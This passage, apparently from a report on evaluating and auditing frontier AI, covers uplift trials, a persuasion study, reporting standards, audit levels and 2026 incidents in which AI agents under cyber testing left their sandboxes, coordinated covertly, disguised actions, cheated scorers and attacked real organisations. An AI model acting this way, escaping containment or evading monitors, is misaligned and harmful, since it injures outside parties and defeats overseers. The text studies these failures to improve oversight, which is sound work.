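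Results on partial progress are also easy to misread. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, but these are far from 21 separate confirmations, because the same people appear at every step of a task and nobody reaches a late step without passing the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues used a model suited to ordered steps and found probabilities of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. This is decent evidence of some benefit but little guide to its size.

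Hong and colleagues avoid these mistakes. They put the result for all participants first and label the pooled estimate as a later addition. Their summary, that the models "did not substantially increase" completion, is still a little stronger than the data support, because their interval extends to an effect of 2.6 times, which would be substantial.

Other studies include less detail that readers can check. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier experiments and lists one laboratory study with eight participants and no reported statistical method.

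The choice of task can matter as much as the statistics. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI clearly outperformed those with only the internet. The same comparison of experiments reports that the study had 57 novices, used models from about the same period as Active Site's, and found the AI group's accuracy to be 4.16 times the control group's. The two results are compatible because answering a question about an experiment is different from carrying one out. But an evaluator who knew only computer-based tests could easily mistake the larger figure for a measure of what novices can do in a laboratory.

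### Persuasion: a different set of experts

Almost none of the laboratory skills would help someone study whether AI can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and the team later added a follow-up.

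In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed the position by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and the researchers measured every effect against that group. AI moved opinion by about 13 points, more than any group of humans did.

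| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

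Much of the skill was in choosing and motivating the human opponents. If the researchers had used only random online workers, they would have reported a lead almost twice as large as the one over elite debaters. Instead they ran a tournament with 1,154 contestants to find good amateurs, and recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They paid the debaters to prepare, let them choose the topics and offered prizes of up to £1,000. To do this, a team needs to understand incentives and recruitment, and have enough contacts in competitive debating to find 56 debaters of that standard.

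The statistics were difficult for a different reason than in the biology trial, because there were plenty of conversations but they weren't independent of each other. In the third experiment, 19 canvassers from a single firm held 975 conversations. An analyst who treated these as 975 independent tests would be far too confident about how canvassers in general perform. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model that accounts for repeated conversations by the same persuader and by the same participant. In the first two experiments, participants with human partners were also more likely to leave before the final rating. The researchers calculated how much this could have distorted the result and found that AI would still have been ahead.

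The persuasion researchers did no formal sample-size calculation. They recruited as many people as they could, aiming for about 1,000 conversations per group of human persuaders. This was feasible because a typical conversation took 14 minutes, whereas the biology trial involved 156 hours of laboratory sessions per person. A reviewer has to look at how precise the results were, because a standard that only required a sample-size calculation would have passed the biology trial, which was too small, and failed the persuasion study, which had an ample sample.

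The researchers ran further experiments to explain the AI's lead. They let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead over debaters shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, though the debaters' own improvement could have been chance. The researchers then limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). This suggests that the lead came largely from how much text the AI could produce and how fast. A team that skipped this test might have attributed the lead to better arguments or a deeper understanding of people. Because the researchers limited length and speed together, they can't say which matters more.

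A headline about AI beating experts could also mislead readers about how long the effect lasts. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human effect on opinion or any effect on donations. The experiments covered only text conversations between strangers, so they provide little evidence about speeches or advice from a friend.

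The ethical problems concerned consent and privacy rather than infection. Participants agreed to take part without knowing whether they would talk to a machine, and review bodies at the Oxford Internet Institute and AISI approved the research. The researchers published their data and code but withheld most transcripts, which often contain personal details and could help someone train a more persuasive model.

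The division of labour also differed. Eight authors from four institutions took part, but Kobi Hackenburg designed and ran all four experiments, did the statistical analysis and wrote the first draft, while colleagues advised on methods and built the software. One well-trained social scientist with good support can apparently lead most of a persuasion evaluation.

### What STREAM reveals about evaluators

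Outsiders rarely see the work, so they depend on what developers publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns full, half or no marks on each one that applies. Developers have to explain which threat a test is meant to inform, how they built and graded it, which safeguards were on and how they brought out the model's abilities. They also have to report the uncertainty in the scores, compare them with human performance and say what evidence would have changed their conclusions. They may withhold dangerous details if an independent body sees those details and vouches for them.

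Some of the criteria cover the people who worked on the evaluation. Developers must give the qualifications and affiliations of whoever wrote the answer key. If they used an unmodified public benchmark, naming the designers' institution is enough. If humans graded the answers, the report must state their specific qualifications, such as a doctorate in microbiology. For full marks it must also say how many graders there were, how the developer recruited them and how closely their grades agreed.

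An outsider could judge some of the team's competence from this. The agreement figure is particularly useful because it comes from the graders' work, although graders who agree can all be wrong. But the checklist has no item on the qualifications of the engineers who did the elicitation or the people who analysed the results, whereas the EU's Code of Practice lists indicative qualifications for evaluation teams. A reader who knows the methods well can try to infer the engineers' and analysts' skill from the methods they describe. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, and that a report can satisfy it even if the evaluation behind it is badly flawed.

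The standard is also less suited to experiments with people. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for benchmarks and say it is not sufficient for uplift studies, on which they offer only preliminary guidance. A developer that named its virologists and gave its success rates with an interval could score well without reporting how it assigned participants, how many dropped out or how large a difference it had planned to detect. Hong and colleagues published all three details and their analysis code, so a reader with some training in statistics can work out that their trial was about a quarter of the size it needed to be.

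## Cyber evaluations that reached real systems in 2026

A badly run cyber evaluation can mislead readers, like a biology trial with too few participants, but it can also harm people who never agreed to take part. In 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems and tried to deceive strangers during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI have all disclosed incidents. These organisations employ many security specialists, so the incidents mainly show what the work requires besides security expertise.

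Evaluators usually run hacking tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. They often switch off the model's safeguards, so the sandbox and the people monitoring it are the main protection for everyone else.

### Irregular's tests for four developers

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which reached real targets. All six used a test environment from Irregular, an Israeli security company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models at first mistook real systems for part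 of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model collected login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems.

The earliest incidents date from April, and nobody noticed them at the time. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI announced on 21 July that OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found all three incidents, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the three affected organisations. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Since a two-day search was enough to find the incidents, evidence of the earliest breach had probably been available in the transcripts for 12 to 16 weeks.

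On 6 August, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it had had a similar incident. In a statement quoted by The News, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta was still investigating. OpenAI also reported that a misconfiguration had put its models online during an Irregular test that was supposed to be isolated. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Google also disclosed an incident in a test overseen by Irregular, but does not give the date, model or victim.

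At a Bloomberg event on 3 November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said that the isolation controls had not been set up as intended and that the fix was "actually very straightforward". He added that Irregular had solved the problem the same day, presumably the day it was discovered.

The extent of the problem is less clear. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that in August, Irregular attributed the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to the same fault but declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* adds that Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic described three different scenarios. Both companies could be right if the scenarios shared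 a faulty setting, but outsiders can't check because Lahav has given few technical details.

### AISI's test with open internet access

AISI had deliberately connected its own test environment to the internet, so models could reach real systems without escaping. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that several cases had come close to causing it.

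Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, so these shares of runs, 21% and 3%, are not reliable rates for comparing the models. One agent left instructions and online accounts that later agents found and used, so a single bad run may have led to several more. To compare the two models, an evaluator would have to repeat the test with runs that could not influence each other.

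AISI discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

By 25 July, OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face was four days old. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations of models, and it acknowledges that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Its staff clearly knew how to investigate an intrusion, but AISI seems to have lacked a procedure that required someone to reconsider old decisions when models improved or another evaluator had an accident.

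### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI described several warnings its staff saw before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and going online when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents working on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

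After an internal service failed, responders found on 5 July that agents had taken control of it. The responders rebuilt the service with more protection, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were online again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted the company a day later, but only as a customer asking about its own data. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to find evidence on 20 July that implicated its own agents, 23 days after the on-call staff had let the test continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages when they dealt with the failed service, although another team had seen such messages in May.

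METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated the agents' behaviour. The terms of their work excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) identifies faults in the test. Some tasks were impossible because the benchmark's developers had included software flaws that nobody could exploit in the way the task required. METR notes that it is not always easy to determine in advance whether a task is possible. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. As METR understands it, the automated scorer also did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so cheating could have earned a pass.

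OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR also found that agents disguised some of their actions in around 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. These two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each refers to. In either case, an evaluator needs at least one log that the agent cannot alter.

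The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They returned twice, first to clarify how OpenAI had compiled the data and later to get a more complete set. They learned only on the third visit that a term they had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

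### Who or what failed

In all three cases with a detailed timeline, the evaluators took much longer to notice the problem than to stop the tests.

| Models tested | Who ran the test environment | What led to the discovery | How long the breach went unnoticed | Time to stop the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Irregular | A search of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's announcement | About 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Same day |
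| OpenAI's (Hugging Face) | OpenAI | A security alert, then a comparison of evidence with Hugging Face | About 9 days | About a day |
| Several developers' | AISI | General security monitoring | About 3 days | Within an hour |

Individual error probably contributed to what went wrong in Irregular's tests. The isolation controls were wrong, and Irregular had given one fictional target a name that matched a real company's website. A search for the name would probably have revealed the clash. The public accounts do not identify who did this work or how they were trained, so it is impossible to tell whether they lacked skill or, as Lahav suggests, time. One person's mistake would explain why the environment was open, but not why two companies failed to notice for months.

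The decision of 27 June is harder to classify. The on-call staff decided wrongly in hindsight, but OpenAI has not explained their reasoning. The company is only now developing a framework that defines which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate. The staff may have been competent security responders in a badly prepared organisation, since they had to judge an unfamiliar event at short notice without clear rules.

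OpenAI's responders seem to have lacked the ability to recognise what cooperation between agents could lead to. They could trace suspicious activity across a network, but OpenAI says that incidents like this may also need specialists in alignment, safety and model training. The company employed such specialists, so the gap was in the response team. Both OpenAI and AISI also had trouble writing tasks. In some AISI runs, faulty instructions led agents to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. Better instructions alone would not have kept every agent within the rules, because some broke them even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

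The clearest organisational fault was between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic says that checking every internet route before the tests, monitoring the logs live or reviewing transcripts more thoroughly might have prevented the incidents or revealed them sooner. Either company could have done more. Anthropic is treating the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a good way to approach repairs but does not establish which company had agreed to check the connection. Too little is public about Meta and Google to divide responsibility between them and Irregular.

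Evaluators can also be careless with the data they hold. METR (2026) disclosed that a bug in its public transcript viewer had made unpublished evaluation data accessible, and that the database included some sensitive model data by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. A cybersecurity lapse can be grounds for an evaluator to lose its official designation.

### What it takes to run a simulated network safely

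AISI's hacking tests often use a cyber range, a network that imitates a real organisation's systems. One of its ranges requires an attack with 32 steps. Building a range like this takes hackers, network engineers and people who know how defenders work. AISI says that its ranges lack active defenders and that models are not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. It therefore could not tell whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. An evaluator who understood only attacks might have reported success on the range as proof that it could.

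A long attack is also difficult to build correctly. If the builders get each step right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance that all 32 steps work is 0.99³², or about 72%. More than a quarter of such ranges would therefore contain at least one broken step. A broken step lowers the score, and the incidents at OpenAI and AISI suggest it might also lead a model to look for a way around the rules. Someone should therefore run a known solution through the whole range before any model tries it, and again after every change.

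A person who did not build the range should test every connection from it to the outside, because the builder may wrongly believe it is closed. The team also has to decide whether the model needs the internet at all. Lahav and AISI both argue that controlled access to realistic online environments may be the best way to test some models' hacking abilities. If they are right, some tests will need a network connection, and the team would have to let the model download the tools it requires while blocking contact with strangers. The team should also tell the model clearly which systems are out of bounds, which Anthropic thinks might have prevented some of its incidents.

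Live monitoring requires software that scans what the agents do and people who can interpret an alert while the test is running, including outside office hours. The OpenAI alert of 27 June, the start of the main intrusion at Hugging Face on 11 July and the first unauthorised actions in AISI's test on 25 July all fell on a Saturday. Three dates are weak evidence of why nobody acted sooner, but agents work through the weekend, and a team that watches only during office hours could miss two days of activity.

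Whoever is on duty also needs the authority to stop a test without first proving that something is wrong. A false alarm on the 32-step range would waste some computing time and perhaps delay a report, whereas missing a real problem could result in an outside company losing its data. This favours stopping early, provided the team records how each interrupted run affects the results.

After an incident, the evaluator has to preserve the logs, work out whom the models affected and tell them. According to The Decoder, METR also wants developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. This work requires people who can read agent transcripts as well as ordinary security logs.

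### What carries over from penetration testing

Companies have long hired penetration testers to break into their systems with permission, and the field has ways to check their competence. CREST, an international nonprofit, accredits testing companies and certifies individuals through exams, some of which are practical. Under the CHECK scheme, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre approves companies to test the systems of government and other essential services. A qualified team leader leads the work, and team members need security clearance.

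Much of this would suit AI evaluators. A practical exam measures performance directly, because candidates must break into a practice network and an examiner judges the result. A named team leader makes it clear who can stop the work. Penetration testers also agree in advance with the client on targets, excluded systems, stop conditions, what to do if they find real data, and how to keep or destroy evidence, as the SC Media commentary describes. Anthropic's instructions, by contrast, set no limits on where its models could look for the hidden flag.

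A penetration tester chooses each action and can be held legally responsible for it, while an AI evaluator sets a task and must anticipate what an agent might do over thousands of runs, including things no professional would consider. Penetration testers also normally attack a system the client already has, whereas AI evaluators often have to build the target. If the target does not behave as both parties expect, as happened in Irregular's tests, a carefully written scope offers little protection.

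A penetration-testing certificate is also no evidence that its holder can do elicitation, design a fair scoring rule or work out how much a result could vary by chance. A certificate is a reasonable requirement for the person who signs off on a sandbox's isolation, but it would not be enough for the person who reports what the model can do.

### Corrective steps and the evidence for them

AISI says it will require staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is building finer network controls into its ranges, adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checking that agents can solve tasks by the intended route. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. Anthropic had already announced pauses, and it also promised to monitor transcripts continuously and check its contractors more strictly. SC Media reports that Irregular has described work to document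 setups, share forensic evidence and recheck its environments. One academic told The Record that nothing in Irregular's post was "falsifiable by an outside reader", because it gave no dates, no named owners for the fixes and no criteria for checking them.

OpenAI's plan is the most specific about what staff should do. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. The most severe alerts will page someone at any hour, and if the teams cannot conclusively rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. If the monitors had rated the alert on 27 June as severe, the on-call staff would probably have had to stop the test under this rule.

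There is little evidence that these measures work. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the assessment itself, after improving its detection methods with hindsight. A monitor that catches a known attack can still miss an unfamiliar one, or raise so many false alarms that staff stop taking it seriously. METR did not assess the fixes. Anthropic and AISI both said in the summer that they intended to have METR review their incidents, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows that Anthropic's review was still being planned on 31 August.

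Anthropic is somewhat reassured that its newest model was the only one of the three to stop once it identified its target as real. But that model had already broken into a company's application, and Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. Evaluators still have to contain models that behave worse than expected, because finding such models is part of their job.

OpenAI was still adding controls in October. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that since a breach involving Medicare, staff could immediately stop training if a model went online without permission, according to a news report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Kwon was talking about training rather than evaluation, and it is unclear from his remark whether the August measures had failed or were not yet in place.

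Unannounced drills would provide better evidence. A developer could have a scripted agent attempt a harmless but forbidden action without warning the people on duty, then measure how long they took to notice and to stop the run. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes to check regularly whether its controls work. If it ran them on weekends and published the response times, outsiders could judge its readiness without waiting for another accident.

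## Audits of a developer's safety and security practices

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This aim concerns how the company works, so nobody can check it by testing a model. An auditor would ask for the log of past alerts, choose some at random and compare the time of each alert with the time someone responded. They would also interview the people on duty, find out who had the authority to stop a run and look for signs that the log was incomplete. Then they would judge whether the evidence supports the company's claims about its response times.

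These audits take little elicitation but much skill with evidence. For example, if staff had mishandled 5% of a large number of alerts, an auditor's random sample of 20 would have only about a 64% chance of including a mishandled one. A 95% chance would require a sample of 59. Even the larger sample would be no use if the company had left its worst alerts off the log, or if the auditor could not tell a mishandled alert from a properly handled one.

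Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outsiders audit the safety and security practices of all leading developers. Auditors would get secure access to non-public information, verify each developer's safety and security claims, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. According to Brundage and colleagues, no such audits existed at the end of 2025. Several of them work for organisations that could do the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a stake in the proposal.

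### How a correct test can mislead

The main argument for auditing whole companies is that a test can be right about one model and still give a false picture of the developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A company may control its best-known product well while its staff use an internal tool with far broader permissions. It may relax a filter or connect a new tool after the test, so the version in use is no longer the one tested. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company may also defend its public service well but store the model on poorly defended machines, where a thief could copy it and then run it without safeguards.

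Auditors would examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and how. They would examine hardware partly because unexplained computing time may point to an undisclosed training run. The Hugging Face break-in supports this broad scope, because it began in OpenAI's internal testing, which an audit limited to products on sale would not have covered.

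### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how strong an audit's evidence is and therefore how much confidence a reader can place in the audit. They don't measure how safe the company is, so a level 3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
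|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; use of several model versions and some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, internal safety arguments and staff in several departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
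| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

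They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered level 4 infeasible and level 3 very difficult at best, though they thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

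### How the required competence grows

Brundage and colleagues describe who should audit at each level mainly in terms of accreditation, independence and team structure, so readers must infer most of the necessary skills from the audit methods. A small group of good model testers could do much of the work at level 1. They would run their own tests, do some red teaming, read what the company gives them and interview key staff about who reports to whom. They would take most of the company's statements on trust.

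Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. The review was limited because METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*). To work well from a developer's responses, reviewers have to know which assumptions the conclusion depends on and notice when an answer is evasive.

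At level 2, auditors have to repeat a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They also look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test, which requires researchers who can study a model's internal workings. Other team members compare release checklists and decision records with what staff say happened, which is closer to investigative work than to machine learning. Someone also has to combine these findings and take responsibility for the conclusion.

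Level 3 adds accounting for computing power, years of automated monitoring and an assessment of the company's safety culture. Auditors at this level have to recognise which of a developer's constant changes make an earlier finding out of date. At level 4 they have to allow for a well-resourced company actively trying to deceive them. The team would need cryptographers, hardware engineers who can take equipment apart to look for tampering, and inspectors who arrive unannounced, some perhaps with security clearance. Brundage and colleagues compare this work to verifying arms control treaties.

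Looking for deception takes more people, and people with different skills. A virologist who is excellent at finding mistakes in a biology test may not know how someone would hide a training run. Better access does not supply that expertise. METR's new access at Anthropic goes well beyond level 1, but an audit would reach a higher level only if its team could use that access to check the company's claims independently.

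### Expertise and quality control

At a minimum, Brundage and colleagues want auditors with deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. They expect a lead auditor to bring in subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit, because few organisations have all of this expertise. From level 2 upwards, they also expect auditors to be accredited. Nobody accredits AI evaluators yet, so no audit can fully meet the description of level 2.

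The proposed accreditation programme would start with a basic credential in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialties such as capability evaluation, information security or biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let academics and graduate students gain experience. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, similarly wants assurance providers and professional associations to agree on competency frameworks, vet applicants and remove members who break the rules.

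Many experts in frontier AI own shares in the developers, and Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding all of them would leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company under audit and require everyone else to disclose theirs. If a long cooling-off period would keep out too many people, recent employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions.

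Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed American companies. The new body would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's credentials. Two of their suggested checks would measure auditors' performance directly: having a second team repeat an audit with the same access, and measuring how often different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

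### Internal audit: in-house, shared or outsourced

Developers can also set up an internal audit team that examines the company's controls and reports directly to the board. Gomez and colleagues divide its work into audits of models, of the technical systems around them and of governance. Model audits need AI safety specialists, who are scarce, and produce the findings that go out of date fastest. Ordinary IT and security auditors already have most of the skills for system audits, and governance audits rely on established methods such as interviews and document review. A company short of specialists could therefore start with its systems and governance, but it would learn little about how dangerous its models are.

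An in-house team knows the company, can check that problems are fixed and can review highly sensitive material without sending it outside. It may have strong technical staff but little experience of running an audit. If the company recruits auditors from its safety teams, they may have to check controls they recently helped design. Outsiders may also doubt that a company can audit itself impartially, and Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own.

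An outsourced team brings mature audit methods and experience from other companies, and can start quickly. But it may know less about AI than the people it audits, and a vendor that also sells consultancy has a conflict of interest. The company would have to either share sensitive data widely or restrict access so much that the audit loses value.

Gomez and colleagues favour a shared arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company plans the work and brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive evidence can stay with internal staff. This arrangement is probably the easiest way to assemble the necessary skills, but the specialists may have to rely on summaries from internal staff who don't fully understand the evidence. Gomez and colleagues base their comparison on professional standards and existing literature, so it doesn't show that shared teams find more problems in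 practice.

Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits mainly for governance and stable systems, and more frequent or unscheduled reviews where risks change quickly. They note that high-risk areas in other industries usually get an annual audit, but leading AI developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so a developer might release three models between annual audits.

### What third parties add

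In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says that outsiders can confirm a developer's findings, test their robustness with different methods, or supplement the developer's staff. The report has a narrower scope that excludes audits of a whole company, but it is more specific than Brundage and colleagues about the skills needed for each task.

| Task | What the outsider does | Expertise the Forum recommends |
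|---|---|---|
| Replication (confirmation) | Reruns important tests | AI engineering, statistics and knowledge of the risk |
| Methodology review (confirmation) | Checks whether a test measures what the developer claims | Evaluation science and knowledge of the risk |
| Holistic review (confirmation) | Traces the argument from test results to the safety conclusion | Knowledge of the risk, experience with structured safety arguments and systems thinking |
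| Open-ended assessment (robustness) | Applies the outsider's own methods | Elicitation, threat modelling and knowledge of the risk |
| Adversarial testing (robustness) | Tries to defeat the safeguards | Red teaming and knowledge of the risk |
| Supplementation | Designs specialised tests or adds capacity | Deep specialist knowledge that the developer lacks |

Holistic review is the closest of these to an audit. The reviewer looks for faults in reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or ignoring results that contradict the conclusion. Someone could be very good at this and still be unable to break a model's safeguards. A reviewer who works only from documents sees how a company intends its controls to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

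The Forum emphasises that outside assessments complement internal ones, and its members want to use them only "where appropriate". Brundage and colleagues want them to become routine and cover the whole company. The Forum's members would be the companies under audit, so it is unsurprising that they want to decide when audits are appropriate. But the Forum agrees that few experts combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a risk, and this shortage will make either plan difficult to carry out.

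### The Carnegie Mellon trial

Proposals for audits are easier to find than trials of them. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed and tried on two real systems. The framework includes interview questions for everyone from executives to the people an AI system affects. It also has a grid for rating each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for the team's process and its results.

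Two of the team's own researchers used the framework. They interviewed four people about a tool that labelled business documents at a large private firm, and seven about a tool that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They found some real problems. The firm had built its tool partly because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, and one designer said nobody had asked for it. A housing worker wanted to know how the allocation tool affected people but had no way to find out.

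The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they could not test the half of the framework that concerns outcomes. They also did not interview anyone applying for housing. Some non-technical staff struggled with the questions, and one housing worker was unsure whether their answers had helped. Kim and colleagues conclude that assessors need to be able to rephrase questions for different people while keeping their meaning. This skill is a useful addition to a competence standard, because none of the skills the Forum recommends would help an auditor interview a housing officer.

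The trial gives little evidence about whether other people could use the framework. The two users belonged to the team that designed it, and the team revised it between the two cases. Six outside experts gave their opinions after a ten-minute presentation, but none tried it. Most found it sound, though three thought errors could arise from assessors' skills, inconsistent judgments or a failure to establish beforehand what information they needed. One thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, the kind frontier developers make. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory, and part of their funding came from a university centre sponsored by the accounting firm PwC.

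### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard and the researchers' letter

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, mainly concerns the conditions under which third parties evaluate AI. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. They cite its rules that evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, receive pay that does not depend on the result, and be free to choose their own methods. Reports should also identify the evaluator and state the scope of the work and any limits on access or publication. None of these provisions requires competence, and an evaluator could meet them all without knowing how to elicit a model's abilities.

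In their open letter of 18 September, the researchers ask for "deep relevant technical expertise", but they don't explain how a developer could tell which of two teams has enough expertise, or whether expertise in one risk is relevant to another. The standard and the letter are therefore more useful for judging whether an evaluator had a fair chance to do good work than whether it was competent to do it.

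### Competent in form, but blind to the danger

Critics of financial-style audits worry that auditors could follow every procedure correctly and still miss important problems. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the American credit bureau that suffered a major data breach in 2017. An auditor who looked only at documents could have approved Equifax's risk registers and incident policies, but the company had failed to repair known weaknesses, which attackers exploited.

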